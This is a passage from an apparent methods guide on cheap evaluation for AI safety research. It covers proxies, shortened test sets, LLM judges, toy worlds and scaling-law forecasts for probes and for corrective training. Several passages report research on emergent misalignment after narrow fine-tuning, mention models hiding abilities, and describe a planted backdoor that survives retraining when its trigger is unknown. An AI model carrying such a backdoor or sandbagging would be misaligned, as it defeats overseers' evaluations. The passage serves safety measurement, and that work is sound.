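Storing results avoids repeating measurements. A researcher can also reduce the compute each new measurement needs by using a proxy, such as a fraction of the test questions, a smaller judge, or an artificial task that a tiny model can learn in minutes. A proxy can save a lot of compute, but it never measures exactly what the researcher wants to know.

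### What makes a proxy good

Most experiments compare conditions, so a proxy mainly has to put the conditions in the right order. Suppose models trained on three different datasets give misaligned answers 2%, 10% and 25% of the time on the full test. A proxy that gives 20%, 45% and 70% is good for choosing among the datasets, even though it is useless for estimating how often each model misbehaves.

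Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of conditions that the proxy and the real measurement put in the same order. Guessing gives 50%. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured it for the choice of pretraining data. They trained models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1B model on ten multiple-choice tests. Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better collection about 80% of the time, using about 2% of the compute needed for the 1B models. They also tried eight ways of fitting curves through several small sizes, and none did better for the same compute.

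Some tests were much better guides than others. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, ranked the collections well even in tiny models, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was little better than guessing until the models were nearly as large as the target. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain such differences with two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, across the models being compared

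noise = standard deviation ÷ average score, across the last few checkpoints of one run

Suppose the conditions in a study give misalignment rates from 2% to 20%, with an average of 11%. The signal is the range divided by the average, 18 ÷ 11, or 1.6. If the rate in a single run varies around 11% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise is 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 18. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal alone nor noise alone predicted it. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints reduces the noise, and raised decision accuracy for a combined score on 30 tests from 68.9% to 71.3%.

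A high ratio can still mislead, because the signal depends only on the two most extreme models. A proxy that easily separates a badly misaligned model from a harmless one may be unable to rank two defenses that leave 3% and 1% of answers misaligned. The researcher therefore has to test the proxy over the range of results they need to compare.

Neither study measured safety behavior, so the 80% figure is only a rough guide to how well a proxy for misalignment would do. The accuracy a proxy needs depends on its use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the consequences of using a score should set the standard of evidence for it. A proxy can be wrong fairly often if it only helps discard bad learning rates, but it needs to be more accurate if it supports a claim that a model is safe.

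### Smaller test sets

A test question reveals little if every model gets it right or every model gets it wrong. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, turns this idea into a formula. The chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The information one answer gives about the model's ability is a² × p(1 − p). For a question with a = 1, this is 0.25 when the model has a 50% chance of success and 0.05 when it has a 95% chance. It therefore takes about five times as many easy questions as well-matched ones to estimate ability with the same precision.

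In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used this theory to shrink popular tests. They collected answers from 395 models and used those from three quarters of the models to estimate each question's properties. They then divided the questions into 100 groups, putting similar questions together, and kept one from each group, weighted by group size. To score a new model, they combined its weighted results on the 100 questions with the formula's predictions for the rest. On MMLU, a test with 14,000 questions, the estimates were off by less than 2 percentage points on average.

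That is 140 times fewer questions, but random sampling alone would achieve most of the reduction. For a model with 70% accuracy, about 330 random questions would give the same average error, so careful selection reduces the number by a further factor of about three.

A fixed selection of questions can also track a model's progress through training poorly. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that scores on the 100 tinyBenchmarks questions varied more between checkpoints than scores on 100 random questions (30.5 compared with 19.8 on their measure of variation). Their method reduced this to 6.1 by updating its estimate of the model's ability after every answer and then asking the most informative question for that level. It also rarely picks mislabeled questions, because these tend to be poor at separating strong models from weak ones. Compared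 with random questions, it halved the error in predicting how models would rank on a related test when using 10 questions, but reduced it by less than a tenth when using 500.

All these methods depend on results from earlier models, and they can fail on a model unlike any of them. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every question no earlier model could answer gets the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't tell these questions apart when testing a stronger model. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested this by using weaker models to choose the questions and then scoring the strongest 30% of models. Random selection beat every method except one that corrects its estimates statistically. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found that nearly random selection also did best when only a few earlier models were available.

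Safety studies often run into both problems. Few safety tests have published answers from hundreds of models, and model organisms are unusual by design. Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail easy questions while answering hard ones, as a model hiding its abilities might. Most small groups are safer drawing a random sample with equal numbers of questions from each category, and using the same sample for every condition.

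A researcher who only wants to rank conditions can use prompts that leave more room for misbehavior. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a language model rated 240 prompts by how easily each could lead to a harmful but coherent answer. A complaint about a husband that ended by asking what to do rated high, while a question about searing steak rated low. Fine-tuned models gave more misaligned answers to the high-rated prompts. The ratings used only the prompts, so selecting prompts by rating doesn't reuse the study's results. But the misalignment rate on high-rated prompts will overstate the rate on ordinary ones.

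### Tests of agents

Smaller test sets matter most for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 to run one agent on 50 software tasks, and about $800 to run it on all the tests in the study that had cost records. It proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks.

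The shortcut works much better for ranking agents than for predicting their scores. An agent's results depend partly on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and memory. When Ndzomga tested agents with new scaffolds, the best selection methods still ordered 90% of pairs correctly. But they predicted only 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90% when the earlier agents included some with the same scaffolds.

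The filter also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming tasks, had only four. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) found that choosing tasks purely for how informative they are tends to select tasks that are too hard and too similar, which makes the full score harder to recover. Its solution is to choose the most informative tasks within each level of difficulty.

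### Probabilities in place of sampled answers

Small models fail some tests so completely that every condition scores zero. The probabilities they give to the tokens of the correct answer can still show a difference between conditions. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.5 produces the whole answer 0.1% of the time, and one that gives each token 0.6 produces it 0.6% of the time. A hundred sampled answers from each would probably show no difference between them.

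A common measure of this kind is bits per byte. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, so lower is better. Heineman and colleagues compared it with ordinary scores on 30 tests. The table shows decision accuracy when the ranking of 1B models was predicted from the results of 150M models.

| Test | Ordinary score | Bits per byte |
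|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| All 30 tests combined | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the tests. But Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same measurement for the small and large models. The second column therefore shows how well bits per byte in a small model predicts bits per byte in a large one, which may not be what the researcher cares about.

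Magnusson and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting the large model's ordinary score from the small model's probabilities. On two programming tests, this raised decision accuracy from about chance to 80%. On two math tests, accuracy stayed near chance, although it passed 80% when they measured the large models by probability too. A smoother measurement can therefore give consistent results across model sizes and still fail to predict whether the large model solves the problem.

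The probability of the correct answer also doesn't show whether a wrong answer is more likely. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the best wrong option 0.01, it chooses correctly. If more training on the subject raises these to 0.03 and 0.05, the model chooses the wrong option even though the right one has become more likely. In Magnusson and colleagues' experiments, ordinary accuracy and measures that penalize wrong answers tended to become better predictors than the raw probability once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the target's compute.

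Safety experiments can compare the probabilities a model assigns to a harmful and a harmless answer to the same prompt. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice may make all medical text more likely, so only the difference between the two probabilities shows whether the model has shifted toward the harmful answer. An H100 can score 60 such pairs of 200-token answers with an 8B model in about a second, while judging 800 sampled answers costs $4.

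Even paired probabilities can miss differences in behavior. In the study of bad medical, financial and sports advice described at the start, fine-tuning shifted nearly every pair toward the bad answer in all three models. Because the number of shifted pairs was near its maximum for each model, it didn't show that the financial model misbehaved more often than the others when it wrote its own answers. The average size of the shift might have been a better measure. Prewritten answers also work poorly for models that reason first, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning the model has just written.

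### Cheaper judges

Judging was the largest item in the example study's budget, so using a cheaper judge is an obvious way to save money. Drake and Eberstadt replaced GPT-4o, the commercial model that the original emergent misalignment study used as a judge, with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model they ran on a desktop machine. The two judges agreed on 97.8% of 678 answers.

Raw agreement can be high even for a useless judge. GPT-4o labeled 22% of these answers misaligned, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with it on 77.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

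κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two judges that each flag 22% of answers at random would agree on about 65%, which gives κ = (0.978 − 0.65) ÷ 0.35, or about 0.94. This is excellent agreement, but the sample had a far larger share of misaligned answers than most of the study's models produced. The local judge flagged 1.5% of the answers that GPT-4o considered harmless, and the remaining disagreements imply that it missed about 5% of the ones GPT-4o flagged. The table shows what the same error rates would mean if only 1% of answers were misaligned.

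| | 22% misaligned | 1% misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two judges | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Agreement if the local judge never flagged anything | 77.7% | 99% |
| κ | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Share of flagged answers that are misaligned | 95% | 39% |

At a true rate of 1%, this judge would report 2.4%, and at 3% it would report 4.3%. The gap of about 2 points remains, but a threefold difference appears less than twofold. False alarms are a bigger danger if they are more common in one condition than another. If harmful training makes a model blunt, the judge may flag its harmless answers more often, and the researcher could mistake this for misalignment.

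False alarms seem to have been rarer in Drake and Eberstadt's actual experiments, since the judge flagged only about 0.1% to 0.4% of answers from the control models trained on secure code, including any false alarms. These controls can't show how many cases the judge missed. The researchers also labeled 200 answers themselves without seeing the judge's labels, and their labels matched the judge's on 176 (κ = 0.74). Two language models can evidently agree with each other more than either would with a person.

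A judge's error rate can also vary by task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 96% of tutoring answers but only 88% of summaries. A summary may be harmful only because it leaves out a warning, and that omission is easy to overlook. A difference this large matters when a study compares misalignment between tasks.

Reviewing every answer that the judge flagged, plus a few hundred random answers that it didn't, is a better way to check a judge on rare cases than reviewing a random sample of all answers. If 1% of answers are misaligned, a random sample of 200 would contain about two misaligned ones, which is too few. Answers from a model known to often misbehave provide more positive cases, although they may be more blatant than those in the main experiment.

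A small set of trusted labels can also correct a cheap judge's bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a method that, for a simple rate, works out to

corrected rate = cheap judge's rate on all answers + average of (trusted label − cheap label) on the checked answers

If the cheap judge flags 2.4% of 10,000 answers, and in a random sample of 500 of them it flags 12 and the trusted judge flags 5, the correction is (5 − 12)/500, or −1.4 points, and the corrected rate is 1.0%.

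The correction removes the bias, but the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the trusted labels alone. With the error rates above and a true rate of 1%, its standard error is about 0.57 points, compared with 0.44 for the 500 trusted labels, because the judges disagree on more answers than are misaligned. At a true rate of 22%, the correction reduces the standard error from about 1.9 points to 0.8. The method also did worse than trusted labels alone in some of the paper's own tests. With an inaccurate model for detecting deforestation, it needed 40 trusted labels to reach a conclusion that took 35 without it.

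### Toy worlds

A researcher can also replace the whole experiment with an artificial one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* asked whether misalignment spreads more easily to new subjects (such as medicine to finance) or to new tasks (such as giving advice to summarizing). It tested this on real models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and in a synthetic world that allowed control over every part of the training.

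The synthetic world has 48 hidden "steps", which stand in for ideas. Each time a step occurs, the model receives one of several short strings of meaningless tokens that can express it, never the step itself. A domain is a set of 16 steps with probabilities for which step follows which. A program writes each prompt by taking a random walk of three to six steps through a domain. A task is a rule for choosing the answer from that walk, and each rule has two versions, which the researchers called aligned and misaligned. In one task, for example, the correct answer is the last step under the aligned version and the first step under the misaligned version.

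They trained GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters) from scratch on a mixture of both versions, then fine-tuned it to give only aligned answers. Finally, they made ten updates on misaligned answers from one task in one domain and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers elsewhere. By the usual formula, the pretraining takes less than ten minutes on an H100 at 40% utilization.

The real models showed the same pattern. In the main example, misaligned answers to the trained task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one almost unrelated to the training domain. On the other five tasks, the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points. Misalignment in the real models also spread more evenly across domains than across tasks, and its rate was usually highest on the trained task.

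This match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the design partly produces it. Each task uses the same rule in every domain, so a model that learns the rule once will carry any change to it from one domain to another. The match also covers only which tasks and domains are affected, not how often a real model would misbehave.

The toy world is most useful for experiments that would cost too much with real models. When the researchers raised the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, the spread of misalignment from the hardest task to other domains rose from 7% to 15%, while the spread from the easiest task hardly changed. Misalignment also spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well, though this comparison had only six tasks. Both results are predictions to test in real language models.

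The toy world cannot represent harm. Neither version of a rule is wrong or dangerous, and the model has never read about villains, laws or medicine, so the toy world can't show why training on insecure code would make a model praise AI domination. If the cause is a general tendency toward misbehavior that models pick up from human text, as Drake and Eberstadt propose, the toy world leaves out the most important part.

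### How repeated selection breaks a proxy

A proxy that ranks conditions well can still exaggerate the winner's advantage. Suppose the true effects of 20 defenses have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the proxy adds random errors of the same size. The top-scoring defense will beat the average by about 5.3 points, but only half of that lead will be real. Measuring that defense again with new seeds and prompts removes this bias.

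New seeds don't help when the proxy has a consistent flaw. Drake and Eberstadt, for example, didn't count answers written in code as misaligned. A researcher who adjusted the training settings over many rounds to get the lowest misalignment score could select models that write code instead of ones that behave well. Each round makes this more likely, because it keeps the settings that benefit most from the flaw.

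The original test of the proxy also becomes less relevant with each round. A decision accuracy of 80% across a wide range of conditions is weak evidence that the proxy can rank a handful of finalists that all score well, since close pairs are the hardest to order.

### Calibrate, screen, confirm

The first step is to measure a few conditions with both the proxy and the real task, including the harmless control and a condition known to work. Six conditions is a reasonable number. They form 15 pairs, and a proxy that ranked conditions at random would order at least 13 of them correctly only about 3% of the time. Some of the conditions should be as close together as those the researcher will later have to choose between. For proxies that concern pretraining data, a group can use the DataDecide models, which took about 820,000 H100-hours to produce and are free to download.

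The researcher then runs the proxy on all the remaining candidates and keeps several of the best, since keeping only the top one is risky when one comparison in five may be wrong. The researcher tests these on the real task with new seeds, prompts not used in the screening, and the trusted judge. Also testing a randomly chosen candidate that the proxy rejected gives some warning if the proxy is discarding good options.

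The saving grows with the number of candidates. In the earlier budget, a full run with judging cost about $6.70, so testing 20 training sets with five seeds each would cost $670. Calibrating on six sets costs $201, training one model on each of the other 14 and scoring it by probabilities costs about $38, and confirming three finalists and one reject costs $134. The total is $373, a little over half the full price. With 100 candidates, the same routine costs about $590 instead of $3,350.

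A proxy needs to be recalibrated when the base model, judge or prompt format changes, because it may no longer rank conditions in the same order as the full evaluation. The most common such change is a move to a larger model.

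## Predicting larger models from a family of smaller ones

A small group can rarely afford to repeat an experiment on a 72B model with several seeds. It can instead run the experiment on 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B models, fit a curve to the results, and extrapolate to 72B. The small models add little to the cost, since the three smallest Qwen2.5 models together need about two thirds as much computation as the 7B model for the same amount of text. But the forecast is only meaningful if size is the main difference between the models.

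### What the main families hold fixed

If a 1B model from one company flatters its users less than a 70B model from another, the cause could be size, training text, the tokenizer or later safety training. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) notes that such differences have confounded studies of scale that mix unrelated models. Comparing models within a family rules out most explanations other than size, because the developer trained them in the same way on the same or similar data.

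Later model families followed the example of Pythia, which the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2023. Its main models range from 70M to 12B parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) counts 154 public checkpoints per model, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used nine extra seeds at each of five sizes up to 410M. A researcher can therefore vary size, training time or seed while keeping nearly everything else fixed, although the models are weak by current standards.

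| Family | Base model sizes | Public checkpoints from pretraining | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | yes | weak models |
| Delphi | up to 25B | yes | size and amount of text often change together |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | yes | few sizes |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | yes | only two sizes |
| Qwen2.5 | seven, 0.5B to 72B | no | training settings differ between sizes |
| Qwen3.5 (dense) | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B | no | narrow range |
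| Ministral 3 | 3B, 8B, 14B | no | distilled, narrow range |

Delphi is the closest current successor to Pythia. According to Marin's documentation page for one of the models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, every model was trained with the same recipe, using from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, and the release includes several seeds of the larger runs. Many of the models share a compute budget but were trained on different amounts of text. The 6.7B model on that page was trained on only 7 billion tokens, so a smaller model with the same budget was trained on more. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) released another 255 models of this kind, each trained on one of three collections of text with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and tested them on questions about AI risk, among other things.

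Qwen2.5 covers the widest range of sizes, which makes it popular for safety experiments. However, Canale (2026) warns in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that its models differ in architecture and pretraining settings as well as size.

Distillation is a more serious confound, because a distilled model may pick up behavior from its teacher. Google distilled the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 from a larger model but trained the 27B version on text without a teacher. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma 2's largest activations don't change steadily with size, although nobody has shown that distillation is the cause. Mistral made the Ministral 3 models by shrinking a larger model in steps and distilling it into the smaller ones, so even the 3B model comes from a much larger one.

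A group can also train its own family if the models are small. The Chinese-Pythia models in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* come in five sizes, from 14M to 1.4B parameters, all trained on the same 30 billion tokens. Training the largest on one H100 at 40% utilization would take about 180 hours and cost about $620.

### Fitting a curve and testing it

The researcher runs the same experiment at every size, with several seeds each, and chooses a formula that suits the quantity. Error rates that shrink toward zero often follow a power law:

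E = A × N^(−α)

The power law E = AN^(−α) relates a model's error E to its number of parameters N, where A is the error at N = 1 and α sets how fast the error falls. Taking logarithms gives ln E = ln A − α ln N, so the results should lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A power law also suits quantities without an upper limit, such as the compute needed to correct a flaw.

A rate that may rise from near zero to near 100% needs a curve that levels off at both ends. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

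p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b ln N)))

Forecasting in two steps sometimes works better. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predict the loss on a task from model size and the amount of training text, then use that loss to predict accuracy. Marin forecasts benchmark scores in a similar way. Its forecast of loss alone for the largest Delphi model came within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than training the model.

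Before running the larger model, the researcher should write down the formula, the model sizes used to fit it, the forecast with its interval, and how large an error would count as a failure. If the researcher chooses the formula after seeing the larger model's result, that result can no longer test it. It also helps to record a simple alternative forecast, such as that the larger model will behave like the largest one used in the fit.

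Training Qwen2.5-14B to test a prediction takes more compute than training the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B models used to fit it combined, so the budget has to include the test from the start.

### How much a fourth size helps

As an invented example, suppose a monitor misses 20% of harmful answers from a 0.5B model, 16% from a 2B model and 11% from an 8B model. A power law fits every point to within about 5% and predicts a miss rate of 8.4% for a 32B model.

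To get a 95% interval, the researcher multiplies and divides the forecast by

exp(t × s × √(1 + 1/m + (x₀ − x̄)² ÷ S))

Here m is the number of sizes and s is the typical scatter of ln E around the line. x₀ is ln N for the 32B model, x̄ is the average ln N in the fit, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the fitted ln N values from x̄. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and accounts for having to estimate the scatter from the same few points. A line has two constants, so three sizes leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter, and t is 12.7. Now suppose the researcher adds a 0.125B model, and the monitor misses 27% of its harmful answers.

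| Sizes in the fit (invented results) | t | Forecast for 32B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, 2B, 8B | 12.7 | 8.4% | 2.0% to 35% |
| 0.125B, 0.5B, 2B, 8B | 4.3 | 8.5% | 6.2% to 11.5% |

With three sizes, the 32B result could plausibly be better or worse than all the others. Adding the fourth size rules out most of that range, even though that model takes the least compute of any in the study.

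More seeds at the original three sizes wouldn't have the same effect, because they would make each size's average more precise without showing how far the averages of other sizes depart from the curve. The benefit of extra sizes shrinks quickly. For sizes spread evenly over a hundredfold range, Canale's formula gives an uncertainty in the exponent of plus or minus 3.9 times the scatter with three sizes, 1.25 times with four, 0.87 with five and 0.63 with seven.

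### Forecasting how well probes work

Developers who monitor models with activation probes have to train a new probe for each model. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested whether model size and the number of labeled examples predict a probe's accuracy. They used 20 base models from five families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Olmo 3) and trained probes on 32 to one million labeled examples, with three seeds each.

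A classifier that only counted words could separate the labels fairly well on 14 publicly available safety datasets. The researchers therefore built six datasets from pairs of texts that share most of their words. For example, one pair in the truth dataset consists of a statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and a statement that he served in the Marine Corps. The other five datasets cover sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an agent reads).

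Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random pair of positive and negative examples the wrong way round. A useless probe has an error of 0.5 and a perfect one has 0. For a probe that reads every layer and token, with a million labels from the truth dataset, the seven Qwen2.5 models gave

E(N) = 0.147 × N^(−0.216)

with N in billions. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B, about 14% per doubling of size. With fewer labels, D, the error was approximately

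E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B ÷ (B + D√N)

where B is about 3,400. The last fraction is the share of the possible improvement that the probe has yet to make. Qwen2.5-7B has 7.6 billion parameters, so with 10,000 labels the formula gives an error of 0.14, compared with 0.095 when labels are unlimited. Larger models need fewer labels. The 0.5B model took about 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, and the 72B model took 240.

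The power law held in every family, but with different slopes. Doubling model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma 4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in Olmo 3 and 0.93 in Ministral 3. A researcher therefore can't use one family's slope to make predictions for another. Distillation might explain why Ministral 3 improves so slowly with size, but its three sizes span too narrow a range to tell.

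Wu and Wei also refitted the exponent on every set of consecutive Qwen2.5 model sizes, and the real data showed the same problem as the invented example.

| Neighboring sizes in the fit | Range of exponents |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.08 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| All 7 | 0.22 |

The forecasts were tested by fitting to the smallest three or more models in a family, recording a prediction for the next size, and comparing it with the measurement. With the largest number of labels, 72% of 72 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 54% for a straight line through the last two sizes. A miss of 0.02 is large when the error is only 0.06, and the typical prediction was off by 19% of the measured value. Across all numbers of labels, 47% of predictions were within 0.02.

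A harder test used only the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models to predict results for larger Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how often the predictions came within 0.02, across 11 combinations of probe and task.

| Model | Power law | Assuming no change from 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

The fit predicted the next size up no better than assuming no change did, but it was clearly better for the larger models. This is encouraging for small groups, but Qwen2.5 isn't a fully independent test of Wu and Wei's label formula, because they chose the √N in it using all seven Qwen2.5 sizes.

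The forecasts can also help a researcher decide whether to spend money on more labels or on the next larger model. In 45 cases where either would reach a target error, the formulas correctly predicted the cheaper option 33 times, compared with 26 for the simple rule of moving to a larger model when extra labels stop helping. For the 32B model, the formulas predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake a simpler probe, which reads only the last token, at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

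### Forecasting how much training a correction takes

Canale measured a different quantity, the compute needed to train a flaw out of a model. Suppose this compute grows as N^α, where N is model size, and a developer's budget grows in proportion to N. If α is below 1, the correction takes a smaller share of the budget as models get larger. If α is exactly 1, models of every size need the same number of training examples, because the compute per example also grows in proportion to N.

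Canale began with published data on Pythia classifiers from 7.6M to 2.6B parameters, which other researchers had trained to resist adversarial text. The compute needed to bring attacks on a spam filter below 10% success grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A fit that excluded the largest model predicted the compute that model needed to within a 95% interval. But the small models had received up to 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, which probably biased the exponent downward. For the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent's interval was −0.37 to 0.87.

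Canale publicly preregistered the analysis for a new experiment, then trained rank-16 adapters on Qwen2.5 models in 4-bit precision, with the same settings at every size. In three tests, base models from 0.5B to 72B answered two-choice questions about common misconceptions (truthfulness), questions in which the user had stated an opinion (sycophancy), and questions about seeking power, survival or wealth (dispositions). Each run continued until the bad answers fell below a fixed target at two checkpoints in a row without much loss of general knowledge. In a fourth test, Canale planted a backdoor in chat models of up to 14B and tried to remove it. Canale then repeated two of the tests on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B. The intervals below are wider than ordinary 95% intervals to allow for several comparisons.

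| Flaw | Exponent, Qwen2.5 | Exponent, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | −0.53 (−1.33 to 0.00) |
| Dispositions | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 0.30 (−0.43 to 0.82) |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | not run |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | not run |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | could not be estimated | not run |

Under the registered rule, correcting truthfulness and dispositions takes a shrinking share of the budget as models get larger, while the other results are undetermined. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size when the trainer knew the trigger, but the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models when the trainer didn't know it.

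The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks. The untrained models' rate of false answers fell from 53% at 0.5B to 12% at 72B, and the target was 10%, so the largest model had almost nothing to correct. When Canale required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (measured the same way) to 0.57 and the result became undetermined. The same check barely changed the dispositions result. On Qwen3, however, the dispositions result depended on the 0.6B model, and the exponent was 0.85 without it.

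The sycophancy results show why the held-out model needs several seeds too. One unlucky seed made sycophancy look much harder to correct in large models. The first 72B run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, more than the fit without the 72B model had predicted. Canale then ran two more seeds, and both met the target within 256 examples, inside the predicted interval.

The fits also became steeper toward the top of the range. From 7B up, the exponents were 0.63 for truthfulness and 0.59 for dispositions, and the estimated slopes at 72B were close to 1, with wide intervals. Canale proves that the slope rises with model size whenever the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents. In an invented example, correcting one kind of failure takes 10 × N^0.5 units of effort and correcting another takes N^1.5, with N in billions. The total is 11 at 1B, 63 at 10B and 1,100 at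 100B. A power law through the first two points predicts about 360 at 100B, because the faster-growing term is still small at 1B. If effort adds up this way, extrapolating from small models always underestimates the effort that larger ones will need.

The whole project, including development, cost about $360. A small group could repeat it, ideally using more than one seed for the backdoor and adding open-ended questions to the two-choice ones.

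### Parameters, compute or capability

Parameter count is the simplest choice for the horizontal axis, but models of the same size can behave very differently. In Wu and Wei's experiments, a simple truth probe on Olmo 3 7B had an error of 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining and 0.151 at the end of the main stage. Later training also matters. The formulas fitted on Qwen2.5 base models overestimated the error in the chat versions of the same models in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average.

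Mixture-of-experts models have no single obvious size because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, uses 3 billion of its 35 billion. Its probe error was 0.044, between the 0.028 predicted from the dense Qwen3.5 models for its total size and the 0.089 predicted for its active size.

Training compute accounts for how long each model trained. The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text, so compute and parameter count show the same trend, but in Delphi the trends differ. Training compute doesn't reflect differences in data quality, and for a distilled model it leaves out the compute spent on the teacher.

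Measured capability makes it possible to combine families. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models without training any. The method reduces each model's benchmark scores to a few capability numbers and assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability:

capability = (family's slope) × ln(compute) + (family's starting point)

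A single logistic curve relates capability to the behavior being studied. Ruan used this approach to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests. It also gives a small group far more data points than a single model family would.

The assumption that different model families follow the same curve is riskier for safety. Suppose two models from different families have the same capability score, but one gives harmful answers 2% of the time and the other 20%, because their developers trained them differently. No curve based on capability alone can fit both. Researchers should check whether the families lie on the same curve before combining them, and test the forecast on a whole family left out of the fit. Many safety scores also rise with general capability, so a good fit may reveal nothing specific to safety. Canale recommends showing the trend both with and without a correction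 for capability.

### When small models mislead

Some tasks are too hard for small models to show any trend. Marin reports that below about 10²¹ FLOPs, Delphi models score near chance on accuracy measures even while the probabilities they give to correct answers improve steadily. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out Pythia models below 410M because they performed poorly. Including such models flattens the curve, because their scores reflect guessing. Researchers should set a minimum competence before looking at the results, since dropping a size afterward can change the conclusion, as it did for dispositions in Qwen3. This rule can leave too few sizes. Only three of the five Qwen3 models passed Canale's screen for sycophancy, so that test didn't go ahead.

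A behavior that appears at a threshold is hard to forecast even with the right formula. Suppose its true rate follows a logistic curve, with 0.01% at 0.5B, 0.25% at 2B, 4.7% at 8B and 50% at 32B. With 200 answers per model, a researcher might see no cases at 0.5B, one at 2B and nine at 8B. With model size on a log scale, a straight line through the last two observed rates predicts 8.5% at 32B, and a logistic curve through them predicts 31%. If the 2B model also showed no cases, the data couldn't determine the logistic curve's slope. Sampling more answers from the small models helps, as does measuring the behavior's probability directly.

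Neither formula can describe a trend that changes direction. On a question about a popular misconception, a tiny model may answer at random, a medium-sized one may have learned the misconception, and a large one may have learned the correct answer. If the error rate is 50% at 0.5B, 60% at 2B and 70% at 8B, a logistic fit predicts 78% at 32B, while the real figure could be 30%. Running more seeds and sampling more answers at the three small sizes would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong forecast. A held-out model reveals the change only if it is larger than the size at which the trend turns.

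## Which safety findings have held from small models to large ones

A group without the compute to test its forecast on a larger model has to rely on the few well-documented cases in which other researchers tested a small-model finding on larger models. Some of those findings held almost unchanged, others grew stronger or weaker, and at least two reversed.

### Findings that held

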